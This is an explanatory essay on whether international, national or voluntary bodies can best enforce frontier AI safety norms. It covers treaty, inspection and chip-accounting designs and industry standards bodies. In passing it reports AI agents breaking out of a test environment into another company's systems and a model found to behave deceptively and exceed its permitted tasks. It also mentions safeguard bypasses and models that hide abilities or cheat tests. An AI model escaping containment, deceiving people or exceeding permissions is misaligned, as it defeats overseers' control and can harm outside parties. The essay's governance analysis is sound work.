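# Whether a national or international body can enforce AI safety norms better than local or voluntary coalitions

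## The bodies, the norms and the problem they share

AI safety norms are shared rules, some legally binding and some voluntary, about how developers build, test, secure and release AI systems. They most affect frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies compete for the same customers but answer to different governments, so one that follows an expensive norm can lose business to one that ignores it. Proposed remedies range from a company's own written policy to an international organisation with inspectors. The dispute is over whether a cross-jurisdictional body can enforce these norms better than single companies, single states or voluntary coalitions can. Such a body's rules cover developers under the legal authority of several countries or of several states in a federation.

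OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran into the problem in the second half of 2026. In July its AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the steps the company then took: a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a training stage in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models, a hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and new monitoring, with an overhead it put at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. The tighter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra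 model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model over its hacking ability.

OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not slow down with it. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release timelines just as both prepared to sell shares to the public. In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).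 Anthropic released its next flagship on 9 November, Google followed on 10 November, and OpenAI released its next Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's new model ranked first on an independent capability index.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI lost customers by waiting. A week is a short gap, and a model that misreports its own actions might have driven away more buyers than the delay did. But OpenAI alone bore the loss from the lost weeks, while an accident with the shelved model could have harmed people who had never bought anything, damaged every developer's reputation and led to stricter laws for all of them.

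Suppose that holding a model back costs its developer *c*, and that the reduction in accident risk is worth *b* to each of *n* developers. A developer that considers only its own profit will delay if *b* > *c*, but its delay benefits the industry as a whole whenever *nb* > *c*. When *c* lies between *b* and *nb*, every developer would gain if all of them delayed, but none gains by delaying alone. For example, with six developers, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, each ends up with 6 − 3 = 3 if all six delay. If one ships early while five wait, the early one gets 5 and the others get 2 each. If nobody waits, everyone gets 0.

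Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argued that when one company cuts safety work to move faster, its rivals fall behind and cut theirs to catch up, so all of them end up in about the positions they would have held anyway, with riskier products. They also asked why drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom in the same way. Their most plausible explanation was that regulation, self-regulation, liability law and market forces already make established industries pay for more of their safety failures. Those pressures are weaker in AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm falls on third parties, and the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what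 any company could pay.

The argument assumes that being first is worth a good deal, which Askell and colleagues acknowledged may be false. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and where that advantage outweighs the benefits of being first, *c* is small and developers have much less reason to race. Similarly, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued in September 2026 that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). But in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Their statement calls for policy and doesn't measure that pressure, though the signatories include chief scientists, who see it firsthand.

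A developer that delays alone can lose customers to faster rivals. If every rival delays at once, those customers have nowhere to go, so joint delay costs each developer less than the example above suggests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on this point when he called for "pacing", a deliberate slowing of capability growth so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that coordinated pacing would give developers the time they need without losing their commercial position.

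### Coordination and enforcement

Coordination means agreeing on a norm, so that each developer knows what the others have committed to. Enforcement means making the consequences of a breach bad enough that developers are better off keeping the norm. Amodei (2026) wrote in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Coordination can help willing developers, since they are less likely to be holding back alone, and enforcement requires unwilling developers to hold back too.

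Sometimes agreement is enough. Once developers settle on a common format for incident reports, hardly any of them gain by using a different one. But when a norm requires a costly delay, each developer saves *c* − *b* by skipping it. A penalty *p* that follows a breach with probability *q* removes this incentive when *qp* > *c* − *b*. In the example the saving is 2, so a body that catches every breach needs a penalty above 2, and a body that catches one breach in four needs a penalty above 8.

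The Frontier Model Forum coordinates but does not enforce. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and their announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised a charter, an advisory board and an executive board. Amazon and Meta joined later, bringing the membership to six. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a proven commitment to safety and is willing to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. None of these gives the Forum power to investigate or punish a member. It concentrates on severe risks to the public, such as chemical, biological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. Member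 firms fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it.

Governments can also back norms without a clear way to enforce them. In November 2026, six countries, including Canada and France, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of danger and shut systems down when things go wrong. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, it was unclear how anyone would enforce this. In September, Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before release, which Fladgate described as a first for a major model. For about two years, most major developers had let government testers examine new models before or shortly after release, but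 this access had always been voluntary, so Anthropic faced only criticism.

A government can also force a company to act before anyone has agreed on a procedure. In mid-2026 the US government had Anthropic's Fable 5 switched off. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* treats this as proof that Washington can shut down the most powerful models overnight. The episode was chaotic enough that the heads of several rival companies soon backed a plan for an orderly review process.

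Developers can weaken a norm from inside an agreement or from outside it. A defector breaks a norm it agreed to, openly or in secret, while an outsider is a developer or country that never joined. TechCentral calls Elon Musk's xAI the only major frontier lab outside the Forum, though that count leaves out the Chinese developers. xAI has broken no promise to the Forum by releasing models as it likes. Penalties written into an agreement may deter defectors but do nothing to outsiders. Both can free ride, which means benefiting from other developers' safety efforts without sharing the burden. Countries are tempted to free ride too. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a country benefits when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would rather keep its own development advantages, and it may sign an agreement while carrying on through classified programmes or private companies.

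### The range of arrangements

The table lists seven ways of making and keeping safety norms. Where AI has no settled example, the example comes from another industry. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that writes rules for its members and can discipline them, often under government supervision.

| Arrangement | Members | Source of authority | Possible penalties | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
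| One company's policy | The company itself | Its management and board | Internal discipline only, unless a law or contract makes the promise binding | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| State law | Developers that do business in the state | The state legislature | Civil penalties, which the state's attorney general seeks in court | California's frontier AI law, SB 53 |
| Voluntary coalition | Companies that choose to join | Members' consent | None fixed; bad publicity at most | Frontier Model Forum |
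| National self-regulatory organisation | Firms in one industry in one country | Industry rules under government supervision | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the trade | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for US brokers |
| National regulator | All firms in the regulated trade | Statute | Fines; refusal or withdrawal of permission to operate | US Federal Aviation Administration |
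| Agreement between governments | States that sign | States' consent | None in a declaration; a treaty may add some | Bletchley Declaration of 2023 |
| International body with inspectors | States that join | Treaty | Loss of assistance; referral to the UN Security Council | International Atomic Energy Agency |

Real bodies can fit more than one of these rows. The Paris call has both states and companies as members. The European Union spans 27 countries but acts on AI companies much as a national regulator would. In August 2026 it gained powers to inspect models due for release in the bloc, restrict their access to its market and fine their providers, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress.

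An body that attracts many members does not necessarily have the power to enforce its norms. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories, including the United States and China, but *International deal to mitigate AI risks rings a little hollow* found little in it beyond research funding, a new British safety institute and a promise to meet again. A single American state, by contrast, can take a developer to court.

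How many countries an agreement needs to include depends on where the developers are. The United States hosts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, though Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. China hosts DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Alibaba and Baidu, and TechCentral describes DeepSeek and Zhipu as closing in on the frontier. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere. BetaKit counts only the United States and China as leaders of the race, and neither government has signed the Paris call. An agreement among very few countries could cover nearly every frontier developer, but it would need to include the United States and China.

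### What "better" could mean

One body can outperform another on coverage, depth or compliance, and people who argue over which is better often have different measures in mind. Coverage is the share of frontier developers that the rules bind. It can shrink after a rule takes effect, since AI companies can move fairly easily, and Askell and colleagues warned that national regulation might lead countries to compete for them. Depth is how far a norm takes developers beyond what they would have done anyway. Compliance is how often they do what the norm requires. A compliance rate means little without knowing the norm's depth, because a promise to share best practices is much easier to keep than a promise to hold back a finished model for three months. Greater depth also tends to reduce coverage, because each added duty gives some developer or country a reason to stay out.

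Speed has become more pressing. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that some observers expect AI systems that can train their own more powerful successors as early as the summer of 2027. The governments that met at Bletchley scheduled their next gathering, a small virtual one, for six months after that meeting. On 18 September 2026, California's governor ordered an expert group to recommend stronger safety laws within two months, and by 20 November the state had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. These are still only proposals, and passing a law can take far longer than drafting one.

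Accountability concerns who can see a body's decisions and remove the people who make them. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the man proposing the slowdown runs the company that is winning the race. Capture happens when the companies under a body's rules steer it for their own benefit. Fladgate reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, raised this danger in September 2026 when he said that AI companies' requests for exemptions from competition law could look like "moat digging". Formal accountability does not rule out capture, because an agency may answer to an elected legislature and still depend on the companies for nearly everything it knows about their models.

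### Three views

Supporters of an international body with enforcement powers argue that frontier models and their dangers cross borders, so norms will last only if one organisation can inspect and penalise developers in every country that has them. Supporters of a national industry body argue that one country's leading developers, under government supervision, can write competent rules and discipline one another long before a treaty could. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives its planned name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Supporters of local rules and voluntary coalitions argue that companies and states can act now, try different rules and correct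 their mistakes, whereas a single large body would be slow to agree and hard to repair once captured.

Some people hold more than one of these views. Amodei proposed that each company first admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democracies would then coordinate on common standards while governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He added that the steps need not come strictly in that order and that some may be much harder than others.

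## The case for an international body with enforcement powers

One argument for an international body is that national governments have limited power over foreign AI developers. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that most of the most advanced models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach. Those models can still cause harm in Britain. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not yet established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Parliament can punish an attacker in Britain and require British organisations to improve their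 defences, but it has little control over when a developer in California or Hangzhou finishes a model.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, makes the same argument when Goldberg interviews him in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. He calls national action indispensable, but says that AI risks cross borders and that countries differ widely in their capacity to assess them. By his count, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from close to 50 a year earlier.

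Development can move too. A company can rent chips and electricity abroad, and a trained model is a file that someone can copy to another continent in hours. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters, no government can recall the copies. So a country that tightens its rules may lose the developer and still face the risk. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in November of this kind of race to the bottom on safety standards, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

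Suppose again that there are six developers, and each one that delays a model loses 3 but gives all six a benefit of 1. If one country's law makes two of them delay, those two get 2 − 3 = −1 each, while the four abroad get 2 each. Developers under a shared rule break even once it covers three of them and gain once it covers four, so a body can benefit its members without covering everyone. But with four members, each member gets 1 and each outsider gets 4, and every member has a reason to leave. Supporters of this view therefore want inspectors and penalties rather than another declaration, though they disagree about what the inspectors should examine and who should impose the penalties.

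### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models. States would agree on minimum standards for overseeing advanced AI, and each would write them into its own law through measures such as licences and liability rules. National regulators would inspect the developers in their territory, and the international body would then check whether each country's laws and regulator met the standards.

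A country that failed this examination would lose its certificate or be denied one. The other members would penalise it by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI, and they could also stop exporting specialised chips to it. Trager and colleagues suggested that both bans could be conditions of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate.

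If a national regulator licenses a model without the required tests and only national law applies, the country's developers profit from the lax enforcement. Under international certification, they could lose foreign customers and new chips, which would give them a reason to press their government for a stricter regulator. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering as the relevant analogies.

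The body's own verification work is fairly light, since its auditors would mostly read laws, test reports and regulators' files. This also limits what they can catch, because a regulator can keep good records and still miss a secret training run, or choose not to look for one. Customs officers could easily block a subscription to an uncertified chatbot, but they could hardly tell whether engineers had used one to design an imported car. Because the proposal covers only civilian AI, a government could also escape the rules by moving a dangerous project into its armed forces.

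At least one head of state supports tying trade to safety. In a video message to a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron said that agreeing to the principles of the Paris call should be a condition of access to markets. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that he counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories. Macron's version is cruder than Trager's because it would reward a signature rather than an audited record. In either version, the strength of the threat depends on the markets that back it.

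### Inspectors on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has 178 member states and inspects countries to check that they are not secretly building nuclear weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes how inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, 13 of which hold guaranteed seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. The agency cannot punish a state itself, but if the board believes that a state is breaking its obligations, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise military action.

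According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the agency can also start a special inspection when the information it has, including findings from routine visits, isn't enough for it to do its job. An AI agency would need a similar power, since a government that hides a data centre will leave it off the list for routine visits.

Under Belfield's proposal, an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor national rules for frontier developers. Those rules could include reports on how data centres use their chips. A second agreement would bar countries without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips, so chip-exporting states would impose the main penalty without waiting for the Security Council. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a more traditional plan by Robinson (2025), in which the UN would convene the agency, and the United States and China would start negotiating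 at once to establish it by 2028.

Belfield defends the comparison between AI and nuclear inspections because training a model takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy. He accepts critics' objection that a finished model is intangible software, unlike uranium, which inspectors can weigh. But if current trends continue, he writes, a frontier training run in 2030 will be 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's and use 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. Inspectors could find a site using that much power from its power lines alone.

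They could also keep accounts of chips much as the IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material. For each country,

missing chips = made + imported − exported − scrapped − found by inspectors.

Very few factories can produce advanced AI chips, so counting the chips could begin there. Each chip would get a serial number, owners would report sales and breakages, and inspectors would visit data centres to compare the racks with the register. If many chips were missing and the reported sales and breakages didn't account for them, they would have gone somewhere the owner hadn't declared. The register would be least reliable for chips that changed hands before it existed.

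### A treaty that caps training

The most restrictive of the three designs comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop research leading towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's safe applications. Much of the design deals with verification, because the parties don't trust one another.

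The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 20 times the higher limit. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips would have to keep them in facilities open to monitoring.

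The cap on training and the limit on chips depend on each other. The number of operations in a training run is

C = N × r × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, r is the peak speed of each, u is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice and t is the time in seconds. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40% is a reasonable value for u. Sixteen chips would then need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the draft can leave small clusters alone. But 289 chips would get there in 100 days. They would draw some 400 kilowatts with cooling, which an ordinary commercial building can supply, whereas a run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take about 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts. A low cap therefore gives more protection but is much harder to police.

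Small errors in the register would matter a great deal. Suppose a country owns 300,000 chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The other 3,000 could perform about 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, ten times the limit of 10²⁴. Inspectors therefore couldn't enforce that limit by counting chips alone, although the same 1% error would be tolerable if the limit were 10²⁶.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) groups verification methods by how much cooperation they need from the suspected country. Satellite images, energy monitoring and intelligence work need almost none. Inspections of data centres need the host's consent, and tracking devices inside chips need rules that apply before the chips are sold. Outsiders can still monitor a country that refuses inspectors, but satellite images can't show whether a building full of chips is training a new model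 or running an old one.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell the difference. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they held in memory, in a form that inspectors could check later. The developer would keep records of each training run and use them to prove that the run produced those snapshots. Inspectors would then have evidence of what the chips had done, not only where they were. Shavit presented this as a set of technical problems to solve, and it would work only if inspectors knew where nearly all the chips were.

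In the MIRI draft, a technical body set up by the coalition would inspect sites with the help of members' own intelligence, and could demand access to a suspicious site. Evidence of a prohibited run or hidden chips would trigger a response by the members themselves, starting with measures such as trade sanctions and going as far as sabotage or force against the facility. Leaving enforcement to the members avoids a Security Council veto, but it also means that a mistaken accusation between two nuclear powers could be extremely dangerous.

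A cap also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, after five years a training run at the cap would match one that uses 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations today, which is more than GPT-4 took. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. But limits on research are far harder to verify, since a few people with laptops can do some of the work.

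A milder treaty would replace the ban with supervision. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), propose a computing threshold above which developers would need audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Governments might find this easier to sign because most frontier work could continue. But they would have to trust the institutes' judgement about each model, whereas the MIRI draft only requires checking whether a training run exceeds a set limit.

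### The Manchester Compact

No government has formally proposed any of these designs. The most prominent plan with a date is Britain's. In September 2026 Burnham told the UN General Assembly that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, to seek "a single set of global principles and standards". His model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then applied them at home (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). He has also argued that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China let it act as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

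On 30 November he gave the plan more content before a committee of MPs. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" for what it calls the Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
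- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Leaders would agree the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) offered to help developers establish practices that could later inform formal standards, and said that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It could hardly have done so because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, AISI is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation, which Anthropic withheld in September.

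Few people know what form the compact will take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. Some British officials have a two-stage plan in mind. The first stage would set standards, many of them already under discussion, that AI companies could largely police themselves. The second would be a formal global agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles needed much more work.

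Burnham's office hasn't said who would appoint the compact's independent experts, whether a developer could refuse them entry, how dangerous a model would have to be before the rules applied, or what would happen to a country that ignored the rules. Those decisions will determine whether the compact can enforce anything. As it stands, it is no more enforceable than the Bletchley Declaration or the Paris call, although AISI's standards could give inspectors under a later treaty something specific to check. The compact is separate from the ten principles that King Charles III launched with AI companies at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Those principles are not meant to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

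The G20 has the right members. They account for 85% of the world's economic output and 75% of its trade, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*. They also include the home countries of nearly all frontier developers. If they adopted Trager's import rules, few companies could afford to stay outside the system. But the G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors, so its members would have to create inspection and enforcement powers in another body.

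### Vetoes and withdrawal

The governments whose support an international body needs most could also block it. The United States and China each have a veto on the UN Security Council, so if an agency modelled on the IAEA reported a breach by either country, the Council could not punish that country without its consent. Hours before Burnham's UN speech, President Trump rejected what he called attempts to create a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Hornung reports in *Burnham* that when The Economist asked Burnham whether Britain could get Washington and Beijing to agree on supervising AI, he said it "feels challenging". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also concludes that Britain needs the support of both countries. They have agreed to hold talks on AI, but neither has offered to admit the other's inspectors.

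Countries can also leave a treaty. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Critics cite failures like this when they dismiss the IAEA as a model for AI.

Defenders of the nuclear nonproliferation regime argue that a regime can fail in one country and still work in most others. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Inspections were only part of the reason, because American security guarantees also persuaded several allies to forgo nuclear weapons. The precedent is also less reassuring for AI, because a handful of nuclear powers could keep their arsenals while other countries accepted inspections, but a frontier AI agreement would have to restrain the leaders in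 AI.

Designs that avoid the veto altogether give supporters a better answer. Under certification or chip controls, each member decides what to import and export, and no permanent member of the Security Council can block that decision. It would still be hard to do without the United States, since American companies design most advanced AI chips. Belfield also argues that the political starting point isn't hopeless. Key states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, although scientists disagree about how dangerous the coming generations of models will be. Two governments that distrust each other may still sign an agreement if each fears the other's uncontrolled model more than it fears inspection.

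### Negotiation against the pace of AI

Diplomacy has usually moved much more slowly than AI development. The IAEA was founded eleven years before the 1968 treaty that gave its inspections their present role. Some observers think self-improving AI could arrive as early as the summer of 2027, months before the Manchester summit. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, according to enikos.gr. Negotiators usually settle the outline of a summit agreement at meetings in December or January and in March, so detailed talks may barely begin before 2027. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, said that fully formed technical standards would take years.

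Supporters reply that governments can move quickly when they are frightened. G20 leaders first met over the financial crisis in November 2008, and by April 2009 they had pledged an additional $1.1 trillion for the world economy. This precedent suggests that governments can act fast together, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept enforcement. The crisis had already hit the countries involved, and spending money together is easier than letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre. A closer AI equivalent would be a hurried agreement after a disaster, which would come too late if the disaster were irreversible.

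Preparation could shorten the delay. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and offer the text as a guide for research and policy. If an accident changed governments' minds, they would have definitions and inspection rules to start from. Engineers could test chip tracking and data-centre inspections in willing countries before any treaty existed. Guterres wants UN members to set up a framework with independent oversight by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The organisers of the Barbados summit where he made the call had not planned to negotiate rules there, so there is not yet a process for meeting that date.

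National rules can also apply while the talks go on, and under certification they would become the foundation of the international system. The slowness of the talks is therefore a weaker reason not to start them, though it is still a reason not to delay national rules until they finish.

### The danger of a central authority

A body that can stop a training run anywhere has a lot of power, which someone could misuse. Its inspectors would learn which companies were ahead and perhaps how they got there. A dominant member could use safety findings to hold back a competitor's industry, or the largest developers could shape the standards so that only they could afford to comply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists capture by industry and the slow pace of diplomacy among the limits that an AI agency would have to plan for.

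Supporters point to three main safeguards. The IAEA's inspectors can't punish violations, a power left to the Security Council. Reserved and elected seats on the IAEA's board keep both technically advanced states and others involved. Verification can also reveal less than people fear, since Shavit's snapshots are meant to show that a developer followed the rules without giving inspectors the model itself. But every division of power gives an accused country another chance to delay or block a penalty, so governments can't combine the full force of the MIRI draft with the restraint of the IAEA.

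Power is concentrating even without an international body. At the Barbados summit, Guterres said that it was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". On that view, the choice is between a central authority that governments can design and private ones that no one can vote out. This argument has some force against people who see any global body as a threat to freedom, but less against those who prefer national regulation because voters can remove the government responsible for it.

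In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp credited a central body with efficiency and political weight, but warned that it could be slow and brittle and that strict rules would make it harder to attract members. They thought locking in an inadequate structure could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. That risk is greatest for a treaty with fixed numerical thresholds, because a threshold that suits today's chips and training methods may be far too loose or far too strict within a few years. Negotiators could let a technical committee keep the threshold up to date, but its members would then hold much of the power that critics worry about.

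## The case for a national industry body, and the antitrust objection

A body limited to American developers could still cover most of the best-known frontier developers, because they have their headquarters in the United States. It would not need China's agreement or a vote in the UN Security Council. Supporters want the industry to fund the body and supply its experts, and the federal government to back its decisions. Their usual model is FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

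The few companies that build frontier models have much of the knowledge needed to test them. Testers have to know how a model might hide an ability or cheat on a test, and they need enough computing power to run it many thousands of times. A government department would struggle to pay for either. An industry body could charge its members fees and use their methods, and three or four companies could give it access to most of the leading American models.

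A national industry body could also start sooner than a treaty. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in July 2026. He thought setting it up would take "months" and hoped to see it working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He said the other leading developers broadly agreed with him. He needed to persuade only a few chief executives and one administration, though the administration proved harder to persuade than he expected.

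A national body could also impose stronger penalties. A voluntary coalition can at most expel a member, which can then stay in business. Expulsion from FINRA is more serious because federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong, and Congress could make a similar rule for frontier developers. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how much force a government order carries. After reports of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off only foreign nationals' access to the two models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* No voluntary coalition has that power. But the order affected more users than it was meant to, and it left doubts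 about the government's evidence and about who could review it. A standing body with its own testers and a settled procedure might have produced a narrower order.

### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. The body would first choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, to decide which models to test further. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Models below the thresholds, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The same rules would apply to open and closed models from any country.

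At first, frontier developers would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security. Developers would have a say in the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body to learn to write its own and keep them secret. Otherwise, a developer could train a model to pass the known questions without making it safer. The body would revise its tests perhaps every three months.

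Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers. The plan starts as a voluntary coalition and ends close to a licensing system. Hassabis thought the change "could quickly follow", but he didn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. A private body can't bar a product from the American market by itself, so Congress or a federal agency would have to act. Until then, a developer that expected to fail could keep finding fault with the tests, or refuse to take them.

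Support came within days. Fortune (2026) listed Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. The heads of Block, a payments company, and Box, which stores files for businesses, also backed the idea. Neither company is a frontier developer, so they gave up little by supporting it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured something tougher: a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release.

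Neither design would have prevented the summer's best-known accident if it examined models only before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, weeks or months before any customer could have used the model. Biometric Update describes two more cases from 2026 in which AI systems reached external computers while their developers were still testing them. Inspectors have to be inside the company while it trains and tests its models to catch such failures.

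### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei began there in September. Under the first of his three steps, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and study its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone. The same day, Sam Altman posted that OpenAI would match it; ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduced the post. By November Anthropic had started working with its evaluators.

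Evaluators make breaches easier to detect, so smaller penalties can deter them. In the earlier example, a body that caught one breach in four needed a penalty above 8. If evaluators caught four in five, a penalty above 2.5 would be enough. But evaluators can't impose penalties. They can report a breach to the company's board and perhaps the public, and a company that invited them can ask them to leave.

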